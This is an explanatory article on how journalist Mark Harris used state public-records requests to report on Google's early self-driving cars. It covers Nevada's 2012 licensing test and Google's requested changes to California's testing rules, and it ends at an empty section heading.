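# Mark Harris's public-records reporting on Google's early self-driving cars

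## Who is Mark Harris, and how did he get records about Google's cars?

Mark Harris is a British freelance science and technology journalist who lives in Seattle. In 2014 he began asking US state agencies for their files on Google's self-driving car program, about which the company disclosed little, and he based a series of news stories on what the agencies sent him. He used public-records requests, which are written demands for government documents under freedom-of-information laws. Harris tends to call these "FOIA requests", after the federal Freedom of Information Act, but most of the Google material came from states, which have their own laws, such as the California Public Records Act.

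Google began developing its self-driving cars in secret in 2009, according to Harris's *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. The public learned of them in 2010, when John Markoff of The New York Times discovered the program. Google first tested converted Toyota Priuses, then Lexus SUVs, and later small pod-like cars of its own design. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016, according to the company's *Disengagement Report* (2016).

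In Nevada and California, Google dealt mainly with each state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses drivers and vehicles and later began to permit self-driving tests. A car is in autonomous mode when its software is driving. During a test, a trained test driver sits in the driver's seat, ready to take control. Any switch from autonomous mode to human control is a disengagement, whether the software or the test driver starts it. In California, a disengagement was reportable only if it followed a detected failure of the technology or was necessary for safe operation. The state began requiring a testing permit for public roads in September 2014. Before that, companies needed no permit to test there, according to *California Licenses Self-Driving Cars* (Olney, 2014), a radio program with Harris as a guest.

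### From gadget reviews to government files

Harris earned a physics degree at the University of York in 1991 and then wrote for the technology section of Which?, a British consumer magazine. In a 2016 profile by Knight Science Journalism, a fellowship program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he complained that business and consumer journalism held technology writing back. He wanted it to be more like science journalism, "which doesn't take things at face value". As a freelancer he wrote about 200 stories a year, which left little time for that kind of reporting.

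Harris's first serious work with government data was an investigation of faulty defibrillators, the devices kept in airports and other public places to shock a stopped heart. In a 2017 interview with MuckRock, a service for filing and tracking public-records requests, he said he had come across a US Food and Drug Administration press release about the faults. He did what he called "fairly rudimentary data analysis" on the agency's database of failure reports and wrote about why the machines failed. The story helped him win a 2013–14 Knight fellowship at MIT, where he took David Mindell's course on human-centered automation alongside fighter pilots, NASA engineers and self-driving car designers. He also heard Stephen Engelberg of ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, speak about a more methodical kind of reporting.

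When the fellowship ended, Harris and an editor discussed new ways to cover Google's cars. Coverage until then had depended heavily on the company, which decided who got a ride and which figures to release. BuzzFeed News wrote in 2015 that Google had spent five years refusing to answer questions about its plans for the technology. Harris told Knight Science Journalism in September 2014 that his idea was to "sidestep Google's secretive PR machine" and ask who Google must have talked to to get its cars onto public roads. A car on a public road needs a registration, a plate and proof of insurance, and a company that wants favorable rules has to write to the people drafting them. Government offices keep records of these dealings and are legally required to release much of what they hold.

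Such files are slanted because Google wrote its letters to persuade regulators, and officials recorded little beyond what mattered to their decision. Still, the letters show what Google told people with power over it, and a reader could compare that with what the company told the public.

### How the requests worked

Harris began by working out which agencies in which states were likely to have dealt with Google. This was harder than writing the requests, because it was often unclear which department held the files. He sent eight or ten requests, adapted from template letters he found online because each state's law calls for slightly different wording.

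A later request by another journalist shows what such a letter can contain. Stolzoff (2017), in *Uber/Lyft--self-driving*, cited the California Public Records Act by section number and asked the state's DMV for any emails from Uber or Lyft addresses containing any of four keywords, including "driverless" and "autonomous". Stolzoff also said the request had no commercial purpose and asked for the total cost in advance.

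Some agencies reserve the right to charge for records by the page or by the hour. Harris had no budget and said so at the start, and he advised other requesters in that position to do the same. In his early requests, he ignored any agency that wanted money. Every agency replied, the quickest in about two weeks and the slowest in about six. Some were much more helpful than others, and one official even highlighted files he thought Harris would find interesting.

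A few agencies replied that they had no matching documents. Harris suspected that some of them did, and blamed his own wording, which was either too vague for a clerk to act on or so specific that it missed the files. By 2017 he was keeping his requests short, because long ones tend to land in a slow queue for complex cases, and he could always follow up if a short one turned up something. He seldom appealed a refusal; he told MuckRock that a lone freelancer has to be "a bit ruthless" about time. Once he had documents, he used them to get interviews, since officials talk more readily to a reporter who already knows something.

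Harris was also unusually lucky with his Google requests. He told Knight Science Journalism that three or four similar bursts of requests on other subjects had produced little. When he later wrote to many law-enforcement agencies for a project on the data company Palantir, he reported "a shocking rate of non-responsiveness". His Google stories therefore rely on records that cooperative offices could find and were willing to release for free, so the absence of an event from them is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

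Companies can also fight disclosure. In January 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing material the company considered trade secrets, and a Sacramento court sided with Waymo the next month, according to The Next Web's *Court allows Waymo to keep ‘incident’ data under wraps* (2022).

### The stories

The main stories on Google's program, and one on a company that grew out of it, appeared over a little more than two years.

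| Date | Outlet | Subject | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | The Guardian | FBI warning about driverless cars | Internal FBI report |
| August 2014 | Quartz | Google's objections to California's testing rules | Google's letter to the state |
| By September 2014 | The Guardian | Google's proposal to replace track tests with computer simulation | Google's letter to the state |
| September 2014 | IEEE Spectrum | The 2012 Nevada driving test | Driving log and emails |
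| Later in 2014 | IEEE Spectrum | 510 Systems, the start-up behind the first Prius | Nevada DMV emails and application papers, with interviews |
| August 2015 | The Guardian | Google Auto LLC | Vehicle registrations and company filings |
| November 2016 | Backchannel | Otto's driverless truck in Nevada | Nevada state records |

Harris's name is on both IEEE Spectrum articles, and their author notes list him as a contributing editor of the magazine. Knight Science Journalism and Popular Science's *Google vs The DMV* both credit him with the Quartz story and the Guardian story on simulation. *FBI warns driverless cars could be used as ‘lethal weapons’* (Erripis, 2014), a notice on the robotics site Robohub, includes his byline for the FBI story. For the Backchannel story, the source is Harris's own account to MuckRock. The outlets that picked up the Google Auto story credited The Guardian without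 naming a reporter.

The FBI story differs from the others because its main document was an intelligence forecast that had no bearing on how well Google's cars drove. The Strategic Issues Group in the FBI's Directorate of Intelligence wrote it, according to The Week's *FBI warns Google's driverless cars could be used for terrorism*. The analysts expected autonomous cars to make it easier to tail suspects, but worried that criminals might use them as getaway cars or "lethal weapons". eWeek quoted The Guardian's description of the document as "unclassified but highly restricted".

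### A name on a proof of ownership

The 510 Systems story began in April 2012, when Google was applying to license three 2008 Priuses for testing in Nevada. An official at the state's DMV noticed that one of the cars was insured in Google's name but registered to a company called 510 Systems and a person named Suzanna Musick. The official wrote to Anthony Levandowski, a Google engineer, to ask why. Levandowski replied that Google had bought 510 Systems six months earlier and that Musick "is/was their CEO". Google had never announced the purchase.

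Harris traced the company from there in *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google's First Self-Driving Car*. Levandowski had founded it in Berkeley with two fellow engineers, Andrew Schultz and Pierre-Yves Droz, and it made camera and mapping equipment that Google used for Street View. In 2008 a television program asked Levandowski for a self-driving car that could deliver a pizza. His team worked out which electronic signals controlled a Prius, then sent false ones to drive it. They mapped the route from San Francisco to Treasure Island in advance with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Police cleared the traffic and escorted the car, which crossed the Bay Bridge without trouble but then scraped a wall on an exit ramp. The Nevada official's query contained that Prius's vehicle identification number (VIN).

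After that stunt, Google's founders funded a self-driving program under Levandowski and Sebastian Thrun. Thrun was a Stanford computer scientist whose team had won a 2005 robot-car race run by the US Defense Department's research agency. 510 Systems did nearly all of the hardware integration. Google bought the firm, which had about 40 employees, in October 2011 and had some of them sign agreements not to discuss the sale. Google's official history of the program left out the firm and gave Thrun the leading role.

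The emails establish the purchase and the ownership of one car. Harris relied on former employees for his account of who built what, chiefly Bryon Majusiak, one of the company's first hires, who had an obvious interest in seeing it get the credit. Harris suggested that "maybe" the reason for the secrecy was that Google preferred a famous professor as the face of the project. Three years later, he told MuckRock that Google "didn't invent the self-driving car, it just bought the expertise". That claim is stronger than the one in his article, where Majusiak says that Google's people wrote the software and Harris calls that software powerful.

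Harris kept following Levandowski, who had moved to Otto, a self-driving truck start-up that Uber then bought. When Harris watched Otto's promotional video, he realized that the company had not followed Nevada's procedure for testing autonomous vehicles, and he asked the state for its records. Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car partner skirted state rules to get noticed* (2016) summarized the result: Otto had knowingly run the truck without the required license and with no one in the cab, officials were outraged, and the company was not penalized.

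Waymo then asked Nevada for the documents that the state had given Harris, which he learned by filing a request for Waymo's request. The documents included technical information that Waymo took as confirmation that Uber, through Otto, was using its technology, and Waymo sued. A biography of Harris, CASW Showcase's *Mark Harris*, says his request "triggered" the lawsuit. In Harris's own, more modest account, Waymo described the documents as the last piece of a puzzle, which implies that it already had the others, and he had not understood what the technical details meant when he received them.

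### Google Auto LLC

The Guardian reported in August 2015 that Google had set up a limited liability company, Google Auto LLC, in 2011. The newspaper learned this through a request under the California Public Records Act. Kokalitcheva (2015), in *Here's what Google's secret car company is called*, linked the date to Google's switch from Priuses to Lexus SUVs. California's registrations listed Google Auto as the manufacturer of all 23 self-driving Lexus cars, including those involved in a recent series of minor accidents. Google Auto had also applied for each car's VIN.

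Splinter's *Google reportedly set up its own stealth robocar company* relayed more details. Chris Urmson, the head of the self-driving project, became Google Auto's manager in May 2014, the day before Google announced that it would build 100 cars of its own design. Google Auto handled those cars' paperwork with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. It classified them as low-speed vehicles, with a top speed of 25 miles per hour, which exempted them from the more demanding safety requirements and crash tests.

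Anyone can check part of this in a federal database. NHTSA's entry, *GOOGLE AUTO LLC*, lists Urmson as manager at a Mountain View address, low-speed vehicles as the product, and submissions dated August 2014 and June 2015. It also classes the company as both a manufacturer and a "vehicle alterer". The second label probably describes the Lexus work better, since Google was modifying SUVs that Lexus had already built.

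In public, Google was talking about partners. At the Detroit auto show in January 2015, Urmson said the company had begun discussions with most of the world's top carmakers, according to a Reuters report published by Fortune as *Google partners with auto suppliers on self-driving car* (2015). He also named the suppliers behind the new prototype, and IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Self-Driving Car Pals Revealed* took this as a sign that Google would leave car-building to established firms. Urmson told USA Today that making cars was "really hard" and that Google needed a partnership. The Guardian reported that no partnership had emerged by August.

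Google had announced the 100 prototypes itself, and somebody had to register them, whoever was going to build any later model, so the filings don't prove that Google was secretly planning to become a carmaker. In their only statement of intent, Urmson told NHTSA that Google Auto had offered none of its low-speed vehicles for sale and had no plan to. Some of the coverage still leaned toward the carmaker reading. BuzzFeed News saw a company keeping its options open, and Splinter thought the cars would probably be on sale one day.

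The liability explanation is also a guess. Kokalitcheva wrote that Google had "presumably" created the subsidiary to shield its assets if something went wrong. That is a common reason to form a limited liability company, as Splinter also said, and it noted that nobody had sued over the accidents. None of the filings described in the coverage give Google's reason. The subsidiary still existed in December 2016, when Waymo listed it in a report to the California DMV.

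## What did Nevada's records show about the first state driving test?

On May 1, 2012, two Nevada DMV officials rode through Las Vegas in the back of a self-driving Toyota Prius and graded its driving. Google needed the state's approval to test its cars there, and the Prius passed. In 2014, Harris obtained the driving log and related emails, which showed that Google had chosen the route and that its engineers had to take control twice. Officials had not mentioned this when they announced the license.

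### Nevada's rule for test licenses

Google had been involved from the start. In January 2011 David Goldwater, a Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, met Levandowski at a trade show in Las Vegas and suggested that Google seek its first law in Nevada, where the legislature prefers light regulation. Google hired him, according to *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars*, an Associated Press report (Pritchard, 2014). The bill passed that year, too quickly for carmakers to influence it. The DMV then had a few months to write rules for a technology its staff did not know. David Estrada, the legal director of Google X, the division that housed the project, traveled to Carson City, the state capital, for the drafting meetings. Bruce Breslow, who ran the DMV, said Estrada's suggestions made the rules far shorter and less onerous.

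The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012), which took effect that March, required a company to prove that its cars had driven at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode, in varied conditions. The company also had to post a $1 million bond for up to five cars, propose test areas, and demonstrate the technology to the DMV "for approval". The regulation did not specify what the demonstration had to include, who would choose the route or what counted as failure.

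An earlier version, the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Agency Draft of Proposed Regulation R084-11* (2011), was a little stricter. It would have let the DMV deny a license if the demonstration didn't meet a requirement the agency planned to set. The final text has no such requirement, though it still let the DMV reject a car it had reasonable cause to think unsafe. Neither document explains the change.

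### The drive

Urmson sat in the driver's seat in case anything went wrong, with Levandowski next to him. Breslow, a sportscaster and politician, sat in the back with Nancy Wojcik, who was in charge of testing and licensing for the state. Google had mapped the area beforehand and chosen a 22-kilometer (14-mile) route, which the DMV agreed to. Mapping was normal preparation, since self-driving cars of the time needed detailed maps of their routes.

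The DMV had designed a score sheet around common traffic situations. The examiners marked which situations the car met and whether, in each one, it drove itself, needed some help from Urmson or handed over control completely. The table gives the results Harris reported.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Four-way stops near the Strip and the convention center | Breslow recorded the car negotiating them |
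| Pedestrians | The car detected them and stopped |
| Crosswalks | "Extra cautious—designed for safety" (Breslow) |
| Freeway merge | Smooth, up to the speed limit |
| Traffic lights | "Perhaps overly cautious" approaching some of them (Breslow) |
| Bicycle weaving in front of the car | The car backed off, then passed safely |
| Pedestrian running across the street | The car anticipated it correctly |
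| Road partly blocked by construction | The car halted and Urmson took control |
| Some turns | The car needed the driver's help |
| Roundabouts, railroad crossings, unpaved roads, school zones, shopping centers | Not part of the test |

At the construction site, the Prius switched back and forth between autonomous and manual modes before it braked to a stop. Wojcik recorded that Urmson helped with turns but not the circumstances, so it is unclear whether Urmson was correcting a dangerous move or assisting a car that was slow to proceed.

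The count of two is also unclear. Harris wrote that Google's engineers "had to take control of the car twice" but did not list the two occasions. The construction site is presumably one. The other may be a turn, although Wojcik's note refers to "some turns", and the score sheet graded help from the driver separately from a complete handover. Knight Science Journalism reported instead that the car switched into manual mode twice when it ran into difficulties. Under that wording, the software may have started both disengagements, which would be less worrying than a driver having to step in unprompted, because it would mean the car could detect its own limits.

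### What Google ruled out in advance

The gaps in the test were partly due to what Google had told the DMV. Google's policy was that human drivers should take over at railroad crossings without signals. It described roundabouts as "particularly challenging" because many human drivers don't know the rules for them. Its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog, and it warned that the demonstration might not include rain or heavy crosswinds. The test took place in Las Vegas in May, when the average temperature is 31 °C (88 °F), and there was almost no chance of rain or fog.

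Some of the coverage in 2014 overstated what the records showed. Knight Science Journalism wrote that Google had "determined the road and weather conditions", but Harris claimed that the company set limits on them. Business Insider's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Not Always So Hands Off* reported that the car "couldn't do a roundabout", but the score sheet showed only that it had not encountered one. The same article said, more fairly, that a test in Reno in March might have gone differently.

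It is unclear whether Google thought its cars could handle roundabouts. In an email to colleagues, Breslow wrote that the DMV "can't fail an applicant for not being able to navigate a traffic circle" if the applicant says its vehicle can't do it yet. But Harris reported that Google assured Nevada in writing that its cars could operate safely at roundabouts and other features missing from the test, and that they had handled rain well in California. He did not say whether the email or the assurances came first. Google may have expressed more confidence in writing than in conversation, or Breslow may have been reasoning about a hypothetical case.

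### What the public heard in 2012

The DMV announced the license on May 7, 2012. Officials said the demonstrations showed the car was as safe as a human driver, perhaps safer, according to the Associated Press story in KQED's *Nevada Approves License For Google to Test Self-Driving Cars on Public Streets*. "It gets honked at more often because it's being safe," Breslow said. He had made much the same observation on the score sheet, partly as a criticism.

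The announcement, which appears in Insurance-Canada.ca's *Nevada DMV Issues First Autonomous Vehicle Testing License to Google* (2012), described "drive testing demonstrations" on freeways, state highways and neighborhood streets in Las Vegas and Carson City. A DMV committee had then reviewed Google's safety plans, employee training, system functions and procedures for reporting accidents. Neither account mentioned the takeovers or who had picked the route. Two days later, in National Geographic's *Google Gets First Driverless Car License*, Garthwaite (2012) wrote that the Prius found its way around the Strip and other public roads "without help from human occupants", although it had needed some help on the day of the test.

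Harris's article revealed the takeovers, the choice of route and the limits on conditions. Google's political role was already public. ABC News' *Google Self-Driving Car License Approved in Nevada* (2012) had called the company "instrumental" in getting the law passed, and the Associated Press had described the drafting meetings more than three months before Harris's article appeared.

### Did Nevada give Google a pass?

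When Knight Science Journalism asked Harris whether states eager to host Google's innovation were giving the company a pass, he answered "Absolutely". He said the early states had "rolled out the red carpet" in the hope of economic benefits, and that Nevada in particular had accepted a lot of Google's input on its rules.

There is good evidence that the state was keen. Claims Journal (2011) reported that Governor Brian Sandoval rode in one of the cars with Urmson and Breslow in July 2011 and said it was important for Nevada "to be first on this". Google's case to the state included economic development as well as safety, according to Scientific American's *Google Is My Pilot*. Breslow, who had been fascinated by driverless cars since seeing an exhibit at the 1964 World's Fair, shelved other projects to find the $200,000 that the rules would cost. Bryant Walker Smith, a Stanford fellow who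 taught the law of self-driving cars, told Pritchard that "it wasn't always clear who was leading" and described a drafting session at which Google, rather than the DMV, answered the car industry's suggestions.

Political donations do not seem to have played a part. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars*, a longer version of the same report, found that no Nevada lawmaker received a donation from Google in 2011. Besides Google, the DMV also consulted carmakers, insurers, universities and police, according to Lake Tahoe News' *Nevada creates rules for self-driving vehicles* (2012).

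Breslow's email contains the best defense of the test. Nevada was licensing Google to experiment in areas the DMV approved, with two trained people in the car, one of whom could always take over if the software could not handle something like a roundabout. Garthwaite compared the license to a learner's permit, which American teenagers can usually get without taking a road test. By that standard, it was acceptable for the car to stop at a blocked road and for Urmson to take over.

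This argument justifies excluding roundabouts, but it doesn't explain why Google, rather than the DMV, picked the streets. The DMV could have chosen a route within the mapped area and still respected every limit Google declared, which would have made the result more informative with little extra effort. The argument also doesn't support officials' public claim that the car matched a human driver. A drive good enough for a supervised testing license was poor evidence of that, especially when a human had to take over during it. Harris's records weaken the public claim much more than the decision to grant the license.

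### What 22 kilometers can show about safety

The examiners learned from a short drive that the software could not always handle construction, needed help with some turns, and tended to err on the side of caution. They also saw it deal with unplanned encounters with a cyclist and a running pedestrian.

A 14-mile drive is far too short to measure a car's crash rate. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2011, Garthwaite reported, and Scientific American gave a federal count of 5.8 million crashes for 2008. The years differ and the count leaves out unreported crashes, but the figures suggest roughly one crash per 500,000 miles. A car that crashed 100 times as often, or once every 5,000 miles, would still finish a 14-mile drive without a crash more than 99% of the time.

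An examiner would need to see about 1.5 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that a car crashes no more often than that average. By May 2012 Google had logged a little over 250,000 miles, with test drivers in the cars to prevent accidents. Its project later became Waymo, which by 2026 was reporting more than 200 million fully autonomous miles.

Even the takeover rate is only a loose estimate. Two takeovers in 22 kilometers average one every 11, but with so few events, the true rate on similar roads could plausibly be anywhere from one every 3 kilometers to one every 90. Takeovers might have been more frequent on roads Google had not selected. The result also became outdated as the software changed. By the time Harris published the log, Google said it had taught its cars to get through construction zones, and it had released a video of one doing so.

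### An unused license

After the Las Vegas drive, the DMV took the Prius on a second drive in Carson City, and the committee approved the license. On May 4, 2012, the car received gold-on-red plates numbered AU-001. The plates carried an infinity symbol, which Breslow thought was the best way to represent the "car of the future".

Google made little use of its Nevada test license and concentrated its testing in California, where its engineers were based. The license lasted one year, and after it expired in May 2013, Google did not renew it for at least eight months. Harris believed Nevada had been lenient in the hope of attracting an industry. If so, the state had gained little by 2014.

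Google's cars later returned to Nevada under the name Waymo. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved Waymo's application to carry paying passengers in up to 1,000 driverless cars in and around Las Vegas, and the service opened to the public in September 2026. It began around the Strip, according to Chen (2026) in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*. Reuters, in *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, published by KSL, called this the company's "first foray" into Nevada.

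The DMV no longer examines cars before companies test them on public roads, and companies certify their own vehicles instead, according to the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Nevada Administrative Code (2026) requires the DMV to keep records of autonomous-vehicle testing confidential, with some exceptions, so a reporter who asked for a similar log today might not get it.

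## What did Google ask California to change in its rules?

In January 2014 Ron Medford, the safety director of Google's self-driving program, asked the California DMV in writing to change its draft testing rules. Harris later obtained Medford's comments and the agency's replies. The stories that followed described six requests, all of which the DMV refused.

### From draft to rule

California took longer to make its rules than Nevada had. Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 1298, the law that called for them, in September 2012, according to Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Testing Rules* (2014). The DMV held two public workshops in 2013 and published its draft on November 29 of that year. The public had until January 13, 2014, to comment, according to The IT Law Wiki, and the DMV held a hearing the next day. The rules became final on May 19 and took effect on September 16,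 2014.

Google had wanted regulation, and Pritchard wrote that its lobbying campaign was based on asking for it, which businesses rarely do. According to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Permits to test driverless vehicles pass DMV regulatory speed bumps*, representatives of Google and Volkswagen generally supported the draft at the January hearing but urged several revisions. None of the revisions they outlined there concerned the requirement that a company show it could pay $5 million in damages.

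California agencies must answer public comments in writing before they adopt a rule, so the files contained the DMV's arguments as well as Google's.

### Crashes with a human driving

The DMV wanted reports of every crash involving a test car. Medford asked it "to limit required reporting to accidents involving vehicles operated in autonomous mode". He argued, in the paraphrase given by Jalopnik's *Google Wanted To Keep Secrets About Its Self-Driving Cars*, that a crash with a person driving provides no useful information about the software. Volkswagen made the same request and also wanted a minimum damage figure so that bumps and scrapes would not have to be reported.

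The DMV rejected both ideas, according to Quartz's *Google's driverless cars have been involved in three car accidents*. Quartz explained that under Google's wording, unlike the broader rule, nobody would have to report a crash if the car handed control back to its driver in the instant before the collision. A crash could go unreported this way without any bad faith, because a test driver who sees trouble coming and brakes too late has also taken the car out of autonomous mode.

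California also wanted reports of minor crashes so it could learn whether self-driving cars have more accidents than other cars even when they are not at fault, perhaps because other drivers are nervous around them or cannot make eye contact with them at a stop sign. That is a good answer to Volkswagen but a weaker one to Google, which was willing to report any crash in autonomous mode. The DMV could have compromised with Google by requiring reports of human-driven crashes only when they came within, say, 30 seconds of a disengagement.

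Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted the adopted rule, which gives a company ten days to report any accident that arises from operating a test car on a public road and damages property or hurts someone. The rule sets no minimum for damage and makes no exception for human driving. Google's version would have made a difference, since a person was driving in two of the first four accidents under the rule.

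### The case against disengagement reports

The DMV also wanted an annual report of disengagements. Jalopnik reported that Medford asked the DMV to delete the section. Popular Science described a narrower request, in which Google objected to reporting expected handovers in situations the car was designed to leave to a human. Medford's complaint about "an overly broad reporting requirement" is consistent with both accounts.

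Medford's main argument was that the figures would mislead people. Most disengagements in testing happen "for benign reasons, not to avoid an accident", he wrote, so a count of them is not "an effective barometer of vehicle safety". Jalopnik gives missing maps and bad weather as examples of why a car might hand over control. Medford added that the number could rise as Google gave its cars new features, which means a program could look worse even as it improved.

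He was right about the raw count, because a company that tests on difficult streets and tells its drivers to step in early will have more disengagements than one that sticks to empty roads. But the rule the DMV adopted also requires companies to report the type of road, the cause, and the number of miles driven in autonomous mode, and to state whether a disengagement was part of a planned test. Those details help a reader tell a benign handover from a serious one. Some disengagements, such as a driver switching the software off at the end of a shift, don't have to be reported.

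Medford's second argument was that if disengagements came to be seen as penalties, "test drivers may feel pressure to reduce the number". A driver who hesitated for even a second because of that pressure could cause a crash that taking over would have prevented. This is his most serious objection, because it concerns the safety of other people on the road. It is also partly within Google's control, since Google trains its test drivers and decides how to judge them. The risk of having to report more crashes gives a company a reason not to discourage takeovers, but a weak one, because takeovers are so much more common than crashes.

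He also said that the reports would burden both manufacturers and the DMV, and that the agency "does not have the existing engineering expertise to interpret the data". The DMV may well have lacked that expertise, but it had contracted a transportation research group at the University of California, Berkeley, to advise it on the rules. Engineers elsewhere could also interpret the figures if the DMV published them.

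Medford did not want that either. He called the information "highly confidential" and warned that disclosure "could cause great financial harm to Google". If disengagements reveal as little about a car as he had first argued, it is not obvious what a competitor would learn from them. Both arguments could still be right, because a bare total might mislead the public while the descriptions of each failure showed rivals where Google's software struggled. But that would be a reason to keep some of the descriptions confidential, not to withhold them from the regulator.

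Chrysler, General Motors, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz also questioned parts of the disclosure rules, according to Jalopnik. The DMV kept the requirement anyway.

The California DMV changed its mind in April 2026, when it adopted new rules that end disengagement reports. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", which is close to what Medford had written in 2014. Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, a measure that commenters had proposed as a replacement.

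However, the DMV also requires companies to report hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), and companies whose cars are past the testing stage must now report crashes too.

The agency's explanation is also a little odd, because it describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones, while the Assembly's summary repeats the narrower definition, limited to failures and safety. If companies had been reporting every deactivation, some of the noise in the data came from how they and the DMV applied the rule.

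### Simulation instead of a test track

The DMV wanted companies to test their cars under controlled conditions before testing them on public roads. Harris reported in The Guardian that Medford proposed that the state accept computer simulations in place of tests on private tracks or closed roads. In a passage that Knight Science Journalism quoted, Medford argued that simulations were "actually more valuable" because they could put the software through "far more conditions and stresses" than a track could.

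Google tested its self-driving software in a virtual copy of California's road system, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Testing Self-Driving Cars In a Matrix-Style Simulation*. The software had driven more than 4 million miles there, among simulated lane-weaving motorists and wobbly cyclists. The cars had covered about a sixth of that distance on real roads, reportedly within a network of just 2,000 miles.

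Medford had a point, because an engineer can simulate a pedestrian stepping into the road a thousand times, at a slightly different speed each time, without endangering anyone. But simulated pedestrians only do what they are programmed to do, and testing the software alone will not reveal a loose sensor or a slow brake. Track tests cover far fewer situations but test the whole car. Since the two methods find different faults, it makes more sense to use both than to replace track tests with simulation. The DMV still wanted physical tests, Gizmodo reported.

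Gizmodo also exaggerated the proposal when it wrote that Google wanted California to certify its cars "based solely on these virtual tests rather than real driving". The requirement covered only what a company did before it began testing on public roads, where a trained driver would still be in the car, and the DMV did not plan to certify anything at that stage. Under the adopted rule, the company runs the controlled tests itself and must have "reasonably determined" that its cars are safe to take onto the road. The rule does not mention a track or require an official to watch. In that respect, California asked less of Google than Nevada had, where two officials rode in the car.

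At a hearing in March 2014, after comments on the testing rules had closed, Medford suggested that the DMV do road testing itself, which was closer to the Nevada approach, according to the Associated Press' *California puzzles over safety of driverless cars* (2014). He told officials to be careful not to make things "more complicated than they are". By then the DMV was working on separate rules for cars in public use, and his proposal probably concerned those. A short road test would have been even less adequate for these cars than it was in Las Vegas, because they might have no trained driver to take over.

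### Who could sit in the driver's seat

Two more requests concerned test drivers. Stuff's *California* reports, based on documents released under freedom-of-information law, that Google wanted to put politicians and policymakers behind the wheel on public highways. Medford wrote that demonstrations for "key decision makers" were critical and that there was "no substitute for the first-hand experience of sitting in the driver's seat".

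Google had reason to believe in demonstrations, since Nevada's governor had ridden in one of its cars in 2011 and came away enthusiastic. But a test driver has to take over when the software fails, and a legislator with no training is a bad choice for that job. The DMV answered that Google would have a test facility where it could "demonstrate the technology to dignitaries". The adopted rule covers only the person in the driver's seat, so Google could still take politicians on public roads as passengers. A politician who completed the company's training and met the other conditions could also have qualified as a driver, because the rule lets a company designate people who are not its employees.

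Google's other request was to relax the rule on drivers' accident records. The DMV excluded anyone who had been at fault in an accident that injured or killed someone, even if the only injury was a sore neck. Medford's objection that the requirements "should not prohibit people who have been involved in minor accidents" sounds reasonable, but his proposal could also have admitted a driver who had killed someone the year before. According to Stuff, he wanted to accept any driver who had not been responsible for more than one accident causing serious injury or death in the past three years.

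The DMV replied that its standard matched the definition of a "good driver" in the state's insurance code, and that Californians had decided such people were the safest drivers. That is not evidence that people who meet the standard are better at supervising a self-driving car. Still, a company with Google's resources could surely find test drivers with clean records, so the strict rule was only a small burden.

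### Motorcycles and trucks

The draft excluded motorcycles, trailers and vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more from testing. Medford asked the DMV to delete the whole section. "Google is not currently testing any of these vehicles", he wrote, but it was "certainly possible that future testing could include motorcycles or larger commercial vehicles". He thought the DMV should judge each application on its merits instead of ruling out a type of vehicle in advance.

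The DMV kept the exclusions. The one on heavy vehicles lasted until April 2026, when the agency allowed self-driving trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must first test the trucks for 500,000 miles with a driver, ten times the distance required for a car. Heavy trucks can do more damage than cars, which is a reason for the extra caution. It was also a fair reason to postpone trucks in 2014, when the DMV had no experience regulating even self-driving cars.

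In August 2014, this minor request produced the most excited headlines. The Sunday Times reported that Google was lobbying for permission to test self-driving motorbikes and commercial vehicles. Jalopnik's *No, Google Isn't Building An Autonomous Motorcycle... Yet* replied that the newspaper had "cherry picked" a line from Medford, and printed the passage in full. Tonight's *Google can't take you for a ride, yet* (2014) made the same complaint and noted that the letter was seven months old.

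The critics were right, because the full passage opens by stating that Google was not testing such vehicles, and Medford was arguing about what "some innovator" might do one day. It isn't clear who wrote the Sunday Times story, but Harris repeated its claim under his own name in *Google revs up for self-driving trucks and motorbikes*, a short article for Stuff that credits The Sunday Times. He wrote that Google was "looking beyond four-wheels in its bid to dominate autonomous driving", and he quoted the passage's sentences about future testing but left out its opening statement. He also speculated that the idea came from Levandowski, who had once built a robot motorcycle. Stuff's story about politicians and accident records has no byline, so it is uncertain whether Harris wrote it.

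### Secrets, or comments on a draft?

Harris's Quartz story offered "the secrets Google wanted to keep about its self-driving cars". That was a fair description of the disengagement data, which Medford wanted to keep from the public. He said Google's finances were one reason.

The story's opening was less fair. Google's cars had driven more than 700,000 miles in California with only one fender bender, which happened while a human was driving, and the article said that if Google "had gotten its way, you might not know about the episode". *The secrets Google wanted to keep about its self-driving cars* (Erripis, 2014) reproduced those lines on August 25, three weeks before the reporting rule took effect, so the rule Google wanted to weaken was not what had made the accident public.

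The letter was also a legitimate way to seek changes. The DMV had invited comments on its draft, and Google and several other companies sent theirs before the deadline. Even the insurance industry objected to part of the draft at the January hearing. Knight Science Journalism, which admired Harris's stories, acknowledged "nothing new" in a manufacturer lobbying for lighter rules. It thought the interesting part was that Google was asking for exemptions so early, before anyone knew who would use the cars. But the DMV set the deadline, and a company that wants to influence a rule has to comment while the rule is still a draft.

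Harris thought the early states, Nevada in particular, had been lenient with Google. But the documents he obtained show that California's regulator heard Google's objections and refused them one after another. Google may have had more success at the 2013 workshops, and the final rules did let it decide when its cars were ready for the road, but they also required it to report crashes and disengagements to the state.

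## What did the crash and disengagement reports show about safety?

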